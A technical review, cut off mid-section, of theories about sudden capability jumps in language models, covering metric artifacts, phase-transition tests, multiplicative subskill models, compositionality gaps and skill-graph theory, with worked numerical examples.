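# Theories of Real, Sharp Capability Jumps in Language Models

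## What makes a capability jump real

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Developers train it on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters to give the correct token a higher probability. The loss measures how far off the predictions are. For one token it is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is zero if the model gave that token a probability of one, and about 0.69 if it gave it a probability of one half. The average loss over many texts falls in regular patterns, called scaling laws, as models grow and train on more data. Most scaling laws are power laws, in which every tenfold increase in size cuts the loss by roughly the same proportion.

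Individual abilities have often looked far less orderly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones suddenly did well. The paper calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' curve. The standard example is three-digit addition in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 family of models. According to figures cited in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025), the model with six billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, the one with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² arithmetic operations or fewer scored no better than guessing, while models trained with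 thirty to fifty times as many did far better.

The neutral term "capability transition" describes a rise from near-chance to good performance over a narrow range of model size, data or training time. The word "emergent" suggests a cause, and Krakauer and colleagues would reserve it for cases where the network has formed a new internal organisation, whatever the shape of its score curve. The cause matters in practice because, if an ability can arrive within a small step in size, tests on smaller models offer little assurance about larger ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of neural networks, makes this point about hazardous capabilities in particular.

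### Smooth progress behind an abrupt score

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the abruptness can come entirely from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that the loss per token falls smoothly with model size. The chance of getting any one token right, exp(−loss), then rises smoothly too. But the usual score for arithmetic is exact match, which awards a point only if every token of the answer is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, an answer of *L* tokens earns its point with probability *p* to the power *L*. For answers of ten tokens that gives:

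| Per-token accuracy | Loss per token | Expected wrong tokens | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.65 | 0.43 | 3.5 | 0.013 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

If an answer is ten tokens long and errors are independent, per-token accuracies of 0.50, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give exact-match scores of about 0.001, 0.11, 0.35 and 0.60. Per-token accuracy improves twice as much from 0.50 to 0.80 as from 0.80 to 0.95, but the exact-match score rises far less. A small test can hide early gains completely, because a model that gets one answer in a thousand right will usually score zero on a hundred questions.

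Schaeffer and colleagues checked both effects on GPT-3. When they generated more test questions, every model they could query, down to one with 350 million parameters, beat chance at multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct an answer, the sharp jumps became steady improvement.

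Multiple-choice grading also has a threshold, since a model earns the point as soon as it gives the correct option the highest probability, however small the lead. On BIG-Bench, a suite of more than 200 tasks, Google's LaMDA models showed jumps under this rule that disappeared under the Brier score, which squares the gap between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had labelled by hand on BIG-Bench appeared under either exact-match or multiple-choice grading. This share is weaker evidence that the metrics cause the jumps if those two are also the most common metrics in the suite.

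The formula fits the GPT-3 addition curve surprisingly well. It sets −ln(score) equal to *L* times the loss per token, so −ln(score) should follow a power law in model size. Between 13 and 175 billion parameters, it fell from 2.53 to 0.22, a factor of 11, while the model grew by a factor of 13. A power law through those two points has an exponent of about 0.93. Extended down to 6.7 billion parameters, it predicts a score of 0.9%, close to the reported 1%. The three scores can be explained without a sudden jump, although a single point outside the fit is weak evidence.

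The exponent of 0.93 needs explaining, because it means that doubling the model nearly halves the loss on the digits of a sum, whereas the average loss on ordinary text falls far more slowly with size. The metric argument starts from the smooth improvement per token and doesn't explain why that improvement happens or how fast. It shows that a sudden jump in the score is not evidence of a sudden change in the model. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed no more than that. They conceded that token errors are not independent, and wrote that their results do not rule out emergent abilities.

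Wei and colleagues anticipated this objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved at model sizes where accuracy was still flat, as one would expect if the metric argument were right. But on the three of these tasks that required a written answer, the loss curve also had an "elbow" at the size where the score began to rise sharply. On another set of three written-answer tasks, the jumps also appeared under scores that give partial credit.

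Whether a jump is real also depends on which score people care about. *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a December 2023 post on the blog Windows on Theory, gives the example of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump grows smoothly with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply, and both curves are correct. When a long piece of reasoning succeeds only if every step does, the threshold is part of the task itself, and nobody may know in advance how to break the task into steps that improve predictably.

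### The scale axis and the training axis

The 2022 reports looked along the scale axis by comparing finished models of different sizes. Researchers can also look along the training axis by testing a single model's checkpoints, the copies that developers save during training. The two axes are easy to confuse because of how developers build model families. For example, all eight GPT-3 models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, were trained on the same 300 billion tokens.

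Suppose every model learns addition abruptly during training, and larger models learn it after fewer tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters learns it after 150 billion tokens, one with 10 billion parameters after 400 billion tokens, and one with 1 billion parameters after 1 trillion tokens. If all three stopped training at 300 billion tokens, only the largest could add. On a plot of performance against model size, addition would seem to require 100 billion parameters, even though the smaller models only needed more training.

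*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gives good evidence that something like this happens. The researchers trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested checkpoints on twelve tasks. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size. On eight tasks, performance improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar exam in Chinese, and school mathematics problems in both languages), models of all three sizes scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. When the number of training tokens is fixed, loss depends only on model size, so a threshold in loss is also a threshold in size.

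The figure of 2.2 applies only to this experiment, in which all the models shared the same training text, tokenizer and architecture. But other evidence also suggests that performance does not depend on size alone. LLaMA-13B, a later model trained on more tokens and better-filtered data, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU. Size may still set hard limits for some tasks. Wei and colleagues suggest that a problem may require a network with about as many layers as the problem has sequential steps, and extra training would not add layers. Training a small model for much longer would help show whether such tasks require a larger model or just more training.

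Tracking a capability over training also has a practical advantage over comparing models of different sizes, because developers can save checkpoints as close together as they like. GPT-3 has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so nobody can tell a sudden jump in that range from a steep but gradual rise.

### First-order and continuous transitions

Researchers who describe these jumps as phase transitions borrow the term from physics, where it has a stricter meaning. A physicist changes a control variable, such as temperature, and measures an order parameter, which tracks the formation of the structure behind the transition.

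Water's density barely changes between 20 and 99 °C. At 100 °C it boils, and the steam is about 1,600 times less dense than the liquid. Boiling is a first-order transition because density, the order parameter here, jumps. During boiling, liquid and steam exist side by side, and almost none of the water has a density in between. First-order transitions can also be delayed. Very pure water may stay liquid several degrees below its freezing point until a crystal of ice touches it, and then it freezes almost at once.

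An iron magnet, by contrast, has a continuous transition, in which the order parameter never jumps. The order parameter here is magnetization, which shrinks as the iron heats up and reaches zero at a critical temperature of about 770 °C. As the iron cools below that temperature, its magnetization grows steadily from zero, steeply at first, so the graph has a sharp corner at the critical point.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, sketches how a first-order transition could look in training. The sketch pictures two states of the network as valleys in a landscape. In one, the network has memorised its examples, and in the other it has found the general rule. Training reshapes the landscape smoothly, but the model switches abruptly when the general rule's valley becomes the deeper one.

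### Tests of a real jump

A real jump should still appear when a continuous score replaces an all-or-nothing one. Du and colleagues made that switch on MMLU and its Chinese counterpart. The probability of the correct option stayed flat until the loss fell to the same threshold at which accuracy began to improve, then rose gradually. Grading by the top option therefore cannot fully explain the pattern on those exams. However, the gradual rise is more like the way a cooling magnet gains magnetization than the abrupt change when water boils.

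Continuous scores can also mislead in the opposite direction. On three multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues saw the loss on the correct option fall well before accuracy rose, but the loss on the wrong options fell too, because larger models produce less extreme probabilities. The two losses diverged only around the model size where accuracy began to rise sharply. Much of the early, smooth improvement may therefore have had nothing to do with the task. Using several continuous measures at once helps with this problem. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracks word length, vocabulary and two statistics of word distributions, which all shifted together during training.

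In physics, a real transition should become relatively sharper as the system grows, a test that a jump created by the scoring method has trouble passing. Transitions in finite systems are slightly rounded, but near a true transition the width of the rounded region shrinks with the system's size *s* as *s* to the power −1/ν, where the exponent ν depends on the kind of transition. With ν = 1, a system ten times larger has a transition a tenth as wide. A smooth crossover stays rounded at any size. In the exact-match formula, a rise from 10% to 90% takes a 22-fold fall in the loss per token whether the answer has five tokens or five hundred. If the loss follows a power law, longer answers move the rise towards larger models but don't change its width on a logarithmic axis.

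Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, show what running this test properly requires. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later gets unseen ones right. Their task was addition modulo a prime number *p*, which works like adding hours on a clock with *p* hours. They trained one small network design on varying fractions of all the possible sums, for 13 primes, with 50 seeds per setting (a seed fixes a run's random choices, such as its starting weights). Their order parameter was how concentrated the network's internal activity is in its five strongest directions.

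With larger *p*, this quantity rose over a narrower range of training fractions, at around 0.4. The largest variation between runs kept growing with *p*, whereas in a smooth crossover it would level off. A finer sweep with larger primes strengthened the evidence against a smooth crossover, but the comparison covered only one simple form, so it does not exclude all others. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026), which also treats *p* as the size of the system, derives a shrinking transition width along the training axis and compares its theory with 350 runs.

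Bi and colleagues chose *p* deliberately. They argue that adding parameters or layers replaces one kind of system with another, while physics requires a single system that gets bigger. They also reject accuracy and training loss as order parameters, since neither describes the network's internal state. The original reports about language models plotted accuracy against parameters or compute. By this standard, those plots could not have shown whether the jumps were real, and neither could a steep curve from a single system.

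Another sign of a real jump is that an identifiable structure forms inside the network at the same point. Zhao asks for a circuit, a small set of connected components, that predicts the ability. Disabling the circuit should remove the ability, and copying its activity back in should restore it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cautions that changes in behaviour and changes inside the model need not coincide or be equally abrupt. If a structure grows gradually while the score leaps, only the step from structure to answer is abrupt, and measuring the structure would have given advance warning.

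Another check is to repeat the training run, changing only the random seed. Near a first-order transition, the runs should fall into two groups, some with the ability and some without, with few in between. Averaging over seeds hides this split, because a mean score of 50% can come from ten runs that each score 50% or from five that score 100% and five that score 0%. A continuous transition produces no such split, so a single cluster of runs is evidence against a first-order transition but not against a continuous one. Bi and colleagues found a single cluster at each of the two largest primes they examined closely, but another of their statistics somewhat favoured a first-order transition, and they left the question open.

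The most direct way to test whether an ability depends on a structure inside the model is to supply the structure and see whether the ability appears. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that altering the activity of a handful of attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, made abilities appear in language models before they arose naturally. An intervention like this can show that the ability was absent because the structure was missing, but it doesn't show whether the structure would have formed suddenly or slowly.

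### Four forecasts about small models

The most useful disagreement among theories of real jumps is about what comes before the jump. A precursor is a measurable feature of a model's behaviour or internals that, according to a theory, must be present before the jump. Theories can make four different predictions about a small model or an early checkpoint.

One forecast is graded behaviour, meaning that the small model already succeeds a little and a finer score or a longer test will reveal it. The exact-match formula leads to this forecast, and GPT-3's arithmetic results matched it. A short test can easily miss this small success, since a model with a true accuracy of nearly 3% could still get no correct answers in a hundred questions. Early signs of improvement also don't necessarily show at what size the score will rise. Wei and colleagues could see the loss improving while the score stayed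 flat, but they had no way to tell that size.

A theory may instead predict hidden internal progress. The model's answers stay at chance under every score, but some quantity in its weights or activity moves steadily towards the point where the ability appears. This prediction is useful as a warning only if it specifies the quantity beforehand. A large network has so many measurable quantities that a researcher looking afterwards will find one that rose before almost any jump.

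If chance determines when the structure forms, only some training runs should produce the ability. One small model in ten might have the full ability while the other nine have none of it. Their average score of 10% would look the same as if all ten had a slight ability, so distinguishing the two cases requires training with many seeds and reporting each run's score separately. A developer who trains only one large model sees just one of the possible outcomes.

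The last possibility is that no sign of the ability is visible before the jump. Water does not gradually take on the density of steam as it heats, but a cook can still predict when it will boil by comparing its temperature with the known boiling point. Similarly, a theory of this type could forecast a jump only by calculating the threshold from something other than the ability itself, such as the amount of training data. This type is also the hardest of the four to confirm, because a small model that shows no sign of the ability under one measurement may show some under another.

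## Tasks that need every subskill at once

To work out how old a novel's author was when it was published, a model has to recall who wrote it, when that person was born and when the novel was published, then subtract the birth year from the publication year. If each of these four subskills works half the time and their failures are independent, the model gets about 6% of such questions right. At 80% per subskill it gets 41%, and at 95% it gets 81%. Because the task needs every subskill at once, its success rate is the product of theirs, and it stays low until even the weakest subskill is good. Multiplicative emergence is the hypothesis that many capability transitions arise this way.

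### An experiment with coloured shapes

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) proposed the hypothesis in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* after experiments on image generators rather than language models. They trained diffusion models, which produce a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Each picture showed a circle or triangle that was red or blue and large or small, and a three-digit code specified the combination. The 5,000 training pictures covered only four of the eight combinations: large red circles, large red triangles, small red circles and large blue circles. The researchers then asked the models to draw the other four.

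The paper measures how unfamiliar a request is by its concept distance, the number of properties in which it differs from the nearest training combination. Small red triangles, large blue triangles and small blue circles are at distance one, and small blue triangles are at distance two. The networks learned the combinations in order of distance. They got rough shapes and sizes right by the fourth epoch (pass through the training data), but until about the tenth the pictures were mostly red, the colour of three of the four training combinations. Blue appeared in the distance-one pictures around epoch 20 and, quite suddenly, in the small blue triangles around epoch 40. Adding a fourth property, the background colour, did not change the order. The order held only partly for photographs of celebrities sorted by gender, smile and hair colour, where the networks got one unseen combination right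 before the trained ones.

To score a picture, the researchers trained three simple classifiers, called probes, to estimate the probabilities that its shape, colour and size matched the request. For small blue triangles, the average of these probabilities rose smoothly, while their product stayed low and then rose sharply. The model learned colour last, and until then, progress on shape and size could not raise the product. In the extreme case, a picture with the right shape and size but the wrong colour has an average of 0.67 and a product of zero.

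This supports the hypothesis less than it seems to. The researchers defined success as the product of the probe outputs, so the experiment could not have revealed a composite ability that follows some other rule. With only three factors, multiplying also adds little steepness, and the late jump in the product mostly reflects the late jump in colour. The timing also fits the hypothesis poorly. By about epoch 20 the networks could draw large blue triangles and small blue circles, so they could already produce blue, small and triangular shapes, yet they needed roughly 20 more epochs to combine all three properties in one picture. Anyone who had tested the subskills on other pictures would have expected the small blue triangle much too early.

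### How late and how sharp

Okawa and colleagues also give a toy model of how the number of subskills affects the jump. A task needs *n* subskills. At every training step, a model that lacks a subskill has a probability *p* of acquiring it, and it never loses one again. The chance that a given subskill is still missing after *t* steps is (1 − p)^t, since the model must have failed to acquire it *t* times in a row. If the subskills arrive independently, the chance that all *n* are present is

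P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

Solving for *t* gives the step at which P reaches any chosen level:

t = ln(1 − P^(1/n)) / ln(1 − p)

With *p* = 0.01, the formula gives these dates:

| Subskills needed | P reaches 10% | P reaches 50% | P reaches 90% | Subskills present when P is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | step 10 | step 69 | step 229 | 10% |
| 10 | step 157 | step 269 | step 454 | 79% |
| 100 | step 376 | step 495 | step 682 | 98% |

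Tasks that need more subskills are learned later, and their rise is shorter relative to the wait before it. A task with one subskill takes 22 times as many training steps to reach 90% as to reach 10%. With a hundred subskills it takes only 1.8 times as many, so the curve looks far more like a jump on the logarithmic axis that researchers usually use. But the rise is no faster when measured in steps. Going from 10% to 90% takes about 220 steps with one subskill, just under 300 with ten and just over 300 with a hundred, and levels off at 307 as more are added.

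A physicist would therefore not count this as a phase transition. No subskill affects any other, and there is no fixed critical point, because every tenfold increase in *n* delays the halfway date by about 230 steps. The relative width shrinks as *n* grows, but only in proportion to one over the logarithm of *n*. For the rise to take a tenth as long as the wait, a task would need more than ten trillion subskills. In the physical systems described earlier, a tenfold increase in size can be enough.

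The smooth curve is also an average over training runs, since P is the share of runs that have the composite ability at a given point in training. In the toy model each subskill is either present or absent, so any single run gains the ability in one step, when it gains the last subskill. If subskills instead improve gradually, as the colour and size of the pictures partly did, a single run's score also follows a smooth curve.

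### The same formula as exact match

One objection is that multiplying *n* subskill accuracies is the same calculation as exact-match scoring, with subskills in place of tokens. If giving credit for each correct digit removes the jump in GPT-3's addition scores, giving credit for each subskill should remove this jump too.

The mathematics is the same, so any defence of the theory has to rest on the tasks themselves. Windows on Theory argued that some tasks are all-or-nothing regardless of how they are scored. A travel booking fails if the flight is right but the hotel is booked for the wrong week, and a proof fails if one step is false. Partial credit would measure something true about the model, but not whether it can do the whole task.

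This answer treats the jump as a real change in what people can use a model for, but it does not show that anything changed abruptly inside the network. Anyone who had the subskill curves could have predicted the jump by multiplying them. It could still be a surprise if nobody knew the right subskills in advance. A developer might then forecast the next model's loss exactly and still not know which tasks it will solve that a model trained with a tenth of the computation cannot.

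The subskill version differs from a scoring effect in two ways. Its factors are different abilities, which researchers can test separately and which may arrive at different times. It also implies that the jump should disappear on a logarithmic scale, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. If the logarithm of a composite score still turns sharply upwards, then either one factor turned sharply upwards or the score is not the product of its factors.

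### What small models should show

Small models should help forecast performance on the composite task. Each subskill should improve visibly well before the composite task does, and the product of the subskill scores should predict the composite score even when the composite score is too low to measure. In the toy model at step 200, a typical run has learned 87% of its subskills, but a task that needs a hundred of them has less than a one-in-a-million chance of success.

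This forecast is hard to use for long tasks, even if the theory is right. A task of 100 independent steps succeeds 13% of the time at 98% accuracy per step, 37% at 99%, and 90% at 99.9%. A test with a few hundred questions can barely distinguish 99% from 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the step probabilities to find the longest task a model can complete with probability *s* when each step succeeds with probability *p*. That length is ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For an even chance of success, it is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%.

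In their experiment, the researchers gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All the models except the two smallest, which have about four billion parameters each, got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best model's accuracy, that of Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns, and smaller models failed sooner. Because most first-turn scores were near 100%, a test of that single step would have missed the large differences in how long the models stayed accurate.

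Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, looked for the precursors in real training runs. They followed published checkpoints of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters through up to a trillion tokens of training. Their 91 tasks included 38 composites made by chaining simple operations, such as turning "run" into "running" and then into "RUNNING". If a composite's accuracy is the product of its parts' accuracies, it cannot exceed the lowest of them, so the composite should not reach a given accuracy before its parts do. This held in 54 of 76 cases. In 19, the composite reached the given accuracy before one of its parts, and in three, before both.

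That is decent support for the predicted order, though some successes were easy to get, because each model had only about 20 checkpoints and a composite that appeared at the same checkpoint as its parts also counted. All three cases in which a composite came before both parts involved picking out a word's first letter, which suggests that the models did not always build the composite from the operations the researchers had in mind. The order was also similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. The precursors therefore tend to come first, but the evidence that multiplying their scores predicts the composite's score is much weaker.

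### Where the multiplication goes wrong

Multiplying the subskills' success rates gives the success rate of the whole task only if the subskills fail independently. Suppose two subskills each work on half of a set of questions, so the product is 25%. A task that needs both has a success rate of 50% if they work on the same half, and zero if they work on opposite halves.

Sinha and colleagues found that errors depend on one another. When they inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, models made more mistakes later on, including the larger models. Mistakes that follow an earlier error lower the average accuracy of late turns, but they don't affect an all-correct score, because the run has already failed. Multiplying the average accuracies of the turns therefore gives too low a forecast for a flawless run. The smaller models also became less accurate as the conversation grew longer,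 even when every earlier turn was correct, so a forecast based on their first-turn accuracy is too high.

Subskills can also interfere with each other when they share a prompt. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues, 2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly in three out of three attempts when asked alone, and combined several unrelated ones in a single prompt. Accuracy fell by much more than the error rates on single questions would predict. With ten questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science problems, Claude Opus 5 lost about seven percentage points. This seems to happen because models write less reasoning per question when there are more questions. The amount per question typically falls as a power law with an exponent of −0.54, so each of ten questions gets about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone. The loss is largest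 on questions that need long reasoning.

In that experiment, each model failed largely the same questions whatever the size of the group, with a correlation of 0.81. Between different models the correlation was only 0.24, although it rose to 0.56 for models trained by the same recipe. A small model may therefore be a poor guide to which subskills will fail under load in a larger one, even if it shows that some will.

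When one subskill develops later than the rest, multiplying the subskills' success rates still gives the success rate on the whole task, but steady progress on the others gives no warning of a jump, because success depends on the slowest one. *LEAD* (2026) reports that once a model is consistently wrong on a single step of a long puzzle, it has practically no chance of finishing, however competent it is on the rest. If the missing subskill then arrives abruptly, so does the composite ability, and the subskill's own jump still has to be explained. In the image experiments, for example, as Okawa and colleagues added examples of large red triangles to the training data, the ability to change an object's shape appeared only past a threshold number.

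### Combining as a skill of its own

The strongest evidence against this theory comes from cases where a model has every subskill but still fails the composite task. Researchers call this the compositionality gap, which *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines as the share of examples on which a model gets both single steps right but their combination wrong. Earlier researchers found the gap in GPT-3, and the paper confirms it in the newer Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

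*AgentCoMa* (2025) tests everyday problems that need one step of common sense and one of arithmetic. The gap between solving both steps separately and solving them combined averaged 29%, and in about three quarters of the failures the model could do both steps separately. Models trained to reason at length did no better on this measure. Ordinary people solved the combined question about as often as they solved both steps separately. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (Steele and Katz, 2026) provides much weaker evidence. It tested whether models could link facts scattered over several documents. LLaMA-2 13B picked out 82% of the relevant facts and solved 20% of the problems, while LLaMA-3 8B picked out 92% and solved 80%. Each problem took two to four steps, so multiplying the 82% rate across the steps would predict that LLaMA-2 solves between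 45% and 67%. Each model's success rate on the problems rests on just 15 trials.

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) directly compares the composite score with the product of the subskill scores. The researchers taught language models small skills by training soft prompts, which are short blocks of input vectors, while leaving the models unchanged. One set of skills edited a name or a total in a record. The researchers kept only pairs in which each skill was at least 90% accurate alone, so the product rule predicts a combined accuracy of at least 81%. Average accuracy was between 1% and 8% when a model had to apply both skills in one call. It was at least 99% when the model applied the first skill, wrote out the result and applied the second in another call.

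This experiment isolated skills from one another more than ordinary training would. A similar set of skills for rearranging digits worked almost perfectly alongside operations that had been present while the skills were being learned, so the problem is specific to combinations that training did not cover. Still, the experiment shows that accuracy on two subskills does not guarantee accuracy when they are combined, and that writing down the intermediate result can matter more than improving either subskill.

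In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what kind of practice teaches a model to combine operations. They rewarded models for correct answers on operations such as inserting an item into a list or deleting one. Some models practised single operations and others practised sequences, for the same number of training steps. Practising sequences also maintained or improved performance on single operations, but practising single operations did little for performance on sequences, especially those that switched between inserting and deleting. On a task that required merging the results of separate branches, models handled the individual operations almost perfectly, yet the accuracy of those trained only on single operations fell to nearly zero as the problems grew.

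The paper's explanation is that practice on single operations covers too few starting points. In a sequence, each operation has to work on whatever the previous ones produced, and an early mistake spoils everything after it. Merging also requires the model to find and use results from much earlier in its answer. Tests of isolated operations don't reveal any of these difficulties.

A model that has the component skills may nevertheless need little data to learn to combine them. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), models that had already learned the component skills needed less than 10% of the composite examples to learn to assemble them. If this holds more widely, it could produce a real and fairly sudden jump, in which the composite score stays near zero while the component scores are near their ceiling, then rises after a little more training on the right data. The product rule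 would miss this jump because it would have predicted success long before.

Larger models can also fail to solve a problem when they can solve each of its steps. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) split mathematics problems into intermediate steps and tested six models with 8 to 671 billion parameters. On 33 to 48% of the problems, a model solved every tested step separately but never the whole problem, even when given an outline of the steps and all their answers. Removing suspected grading errors lowered this to 24 to 37%.

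Those percentages overstate how common the gap is, because the researchers selected problems on which one model had shown it. The test of the steps was also lenient, since a model passed if it solved each one at least once in eight attempts. A model that solves each of three steps 30% of the time will usually pass, although the product rule gives it a less than 3% chance of solving the whole problem. If the model is given the answers to the steps, unreliability on those steps can't explain its failures, but it must still combine the answers in a final step, which the researchers did not test separately. The failures may therefore come from a general weakness at combining or from the difficulty of that final step.

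### More attempts and longer reasoning

So far the model has had one chance at every subskill. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, work out what happens when it has more. They treat reasoning as a walk over a graph of skills. At each step the model has a probability *r* of choosing the skill it needs next and carrying it out correctly. The chance of completing one skill within *t* steps is then

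S = 1 − (1 − r)^t

A 50% chance of success requires an *r* of 50% with one step, 6.7% with ten steps, and 0.7% with a hundred. If *r* grows with model size, extra steps therefore let the ability appear in smaller models. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues prove that extra steps can also steepen the curve of score against model size wherever *r* is below one half. At *r* = 5%, raising *r* by one percentage point adds one point to the success rate with a single step, but nearly seven points with 20 steps. This can turn a nearly flat curve into a visible rise.

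The effect is much larger for composite tasks. Take a task that needs ten skills in order, with *r* = 50%. A model that has exactly ten steps must get every one right, so by the product rule it succeeds 0.1% of the time. With 20 steps it can repeat failed ones and succeeds 59% of the time, and with 30 steps it succeeds 98% of the time. Three separate ten-step attempts also use 30 steps but produce a correct answer only 0.3% of the time, because each attempt starts over from the first skill.

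These gains generously assume that the model notices when a step has failed, keeps everything it has already achieved and has the same chance of success on every retry. Models that answer directly fall far short of this, since they tend to build on their own mistakes. But Sinha and colleagues found no such tendency in Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering. Reasoning also greatly increased how much models could do in one turn. When asked to add up a list of numbers, DeepSeek-V3 could handle no more than six if it had to answer directly, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, handled over 100.

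Repeating the whole task helps less, and how much it helps depends on how the final answer is chosen. With a perfect checker, one correct attempt is enough, so the success rate keeps rising with more attempts as long as each has some chance of being correct. With majority voting, however, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to win when there are two possible answers and the model is right less than half the time. Sinha and colleagues saw only marginal gains from voting, and *LEAD* reports that voting does not correct a mistake the model keeps making.

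Repeated attempts can't lower the threshold for a skill the model lacks altogether, because *S* remains zero when *r* is zero. They can reveal weak subskills in a small model, so some forecasters rely on them. But if every attempt fails, a subskill may be absent or just too unreliable to show up in that many attempts.

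## Skill graphs that link loss to competence

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) start from the scaling laws and work out how much competence a given loss guarantees, both on single skills and on combinations of skills that never appeared in the training text. Unlike multiplying subskill scores, their approach requires neither a list of the subskills nor a rule for how they combine.

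### Texts, skills and test questions

The theory models language as a huge collection of short texts and a long list of skills. Each text requires exactly *k* skills, which an unknown process draws at random before writing the text. These texts and skills form a skill graph, a network with skills on one side, texts on the other, and a link between each text and every skill needed to understand it.

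The paper's example is a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To understand it, a reader must work out who "they" refers to, follow the "because", and know something about councils, permits and demonstrations. Another sentence with an ambiguous pronoun would need quite different background knowledge, so the paper treats the skills each text requires as a random draw.

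Cloze questions test understanding. They are multiple-choice questions inserted into the text, such as "Who feared violence?" A human reader is certain of the answer, so if a model splits its probability evenly between the two groups, its entire loss of 0.69 on the question is avoidable. Avoidable loss is called excess loss.

Most of a large model's loss is not avoidable, because writers have a real choice of what to write next. The scaling law for DeepMind's Chinchilla models puts the loss at

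1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The 1.61 is the unpredictability of language itself, and the other two terms are the excess. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the excess is about 0.25. Making both numbers ten times larger halves it to 0.12, although the total loss falls by only 7%, from 1.86 to 1.73.

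The theory then assumes that the loss on cloze questions stays nearly proportional to this excess. Arora and Goyal partially justify this by proving that for any excess loss ε on a word, there is a two-option question that the model gets wrong with probability at most √(2ε). But the question is artificial (it asks which of two long lists contains the next word), and halving ε lowers the bound by less than a third, so the proof does not establish proportionality.

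Competence on a skill is the model's success rate on the questions in all texts that need the skill. Competence on a pair or larger group of skills is the success rate on texts that need every skill in the group. A text with five skills counts towards five single skills and ten pairs, and a wrong answer counts against all of them, even if only one skill caused the error. This measure is strict, but it avoids the need to define what combining skills consists of.

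### How badly the errors can pile up

Suppose a model makes mistakes on a fraction θ of the texts, where a mistake means a total loss of at least one half on a text's questions. If the average loss is δ, θ is at most 2δ. When θ is 5%, the failure rate averages about 5% across skills, but it could be much higher for some of them. For example, the errors could be concentrated in texts that need chemistry. Since nobody knows how a trained model's errors are distributed across the graph, Arora and Goyal allow for the worst case.

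Simple counting already sets a limit. If the average error rate is 5%, no more than a fifth of the skills can have an error rate above 25%. Theorem 8 of the paper uses the randomness of the links to do better. Wherever the mistakes fall, at least a fraction 1 − α of the skills have an error rate of at most βθ, provided that

H(θ) < kθ · [αβ log β + (1 − αβ) log((1 − αβ)/(1 − α))]

Here α is the share of skills this guarantee doesn't cover, β is how many times worse than average the covered skills may be, and H(θ) = −θ log θ − (1 − θ) log(1 − θ), with logarithms to base 2.

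The left side measures the number of ways to choose the mistaken texts, which is about 2^(N·H(θ)) for N texts. The right side measures how unlikely a given choice is to be bad. A choice is bad if its links hit some fraction α of the skills β times as often as expected by chance. If this improbability outweighs the number of choices, a random graph almost certainly contains no bad choice. The number of ways to choose the skills hardly matters, because texts vastly outnumber skills.

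A performance curve plots the share of skills covered against the error rate guaranteed for them. The point (0.8, 0.16) means that at least 80% of skills have an error rate of at most 16%. When each text needs eight skills, a model that makes mistakes on 5% of texts comes very close to this point. With α = 0.2 and β = 3.3, the left side of the condition is 0.2864 and the right side is 0.2868, so at least 80% of skills have an error rate of at most 3.3 × 5%, or about 17%, a modest improvement on the 25% from counting.

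The guarantee improves when texts need more skills, because each mistake is then spread over more skills. With mistakes on 10% of texts, the ceiling on the error rate for 80% of skills is 40% at four skills per text, 31% at eight and 24% at sixteen. At equal loss, a model should therefore learn more from complex texts than from simple ones.

### A ladder of combinations

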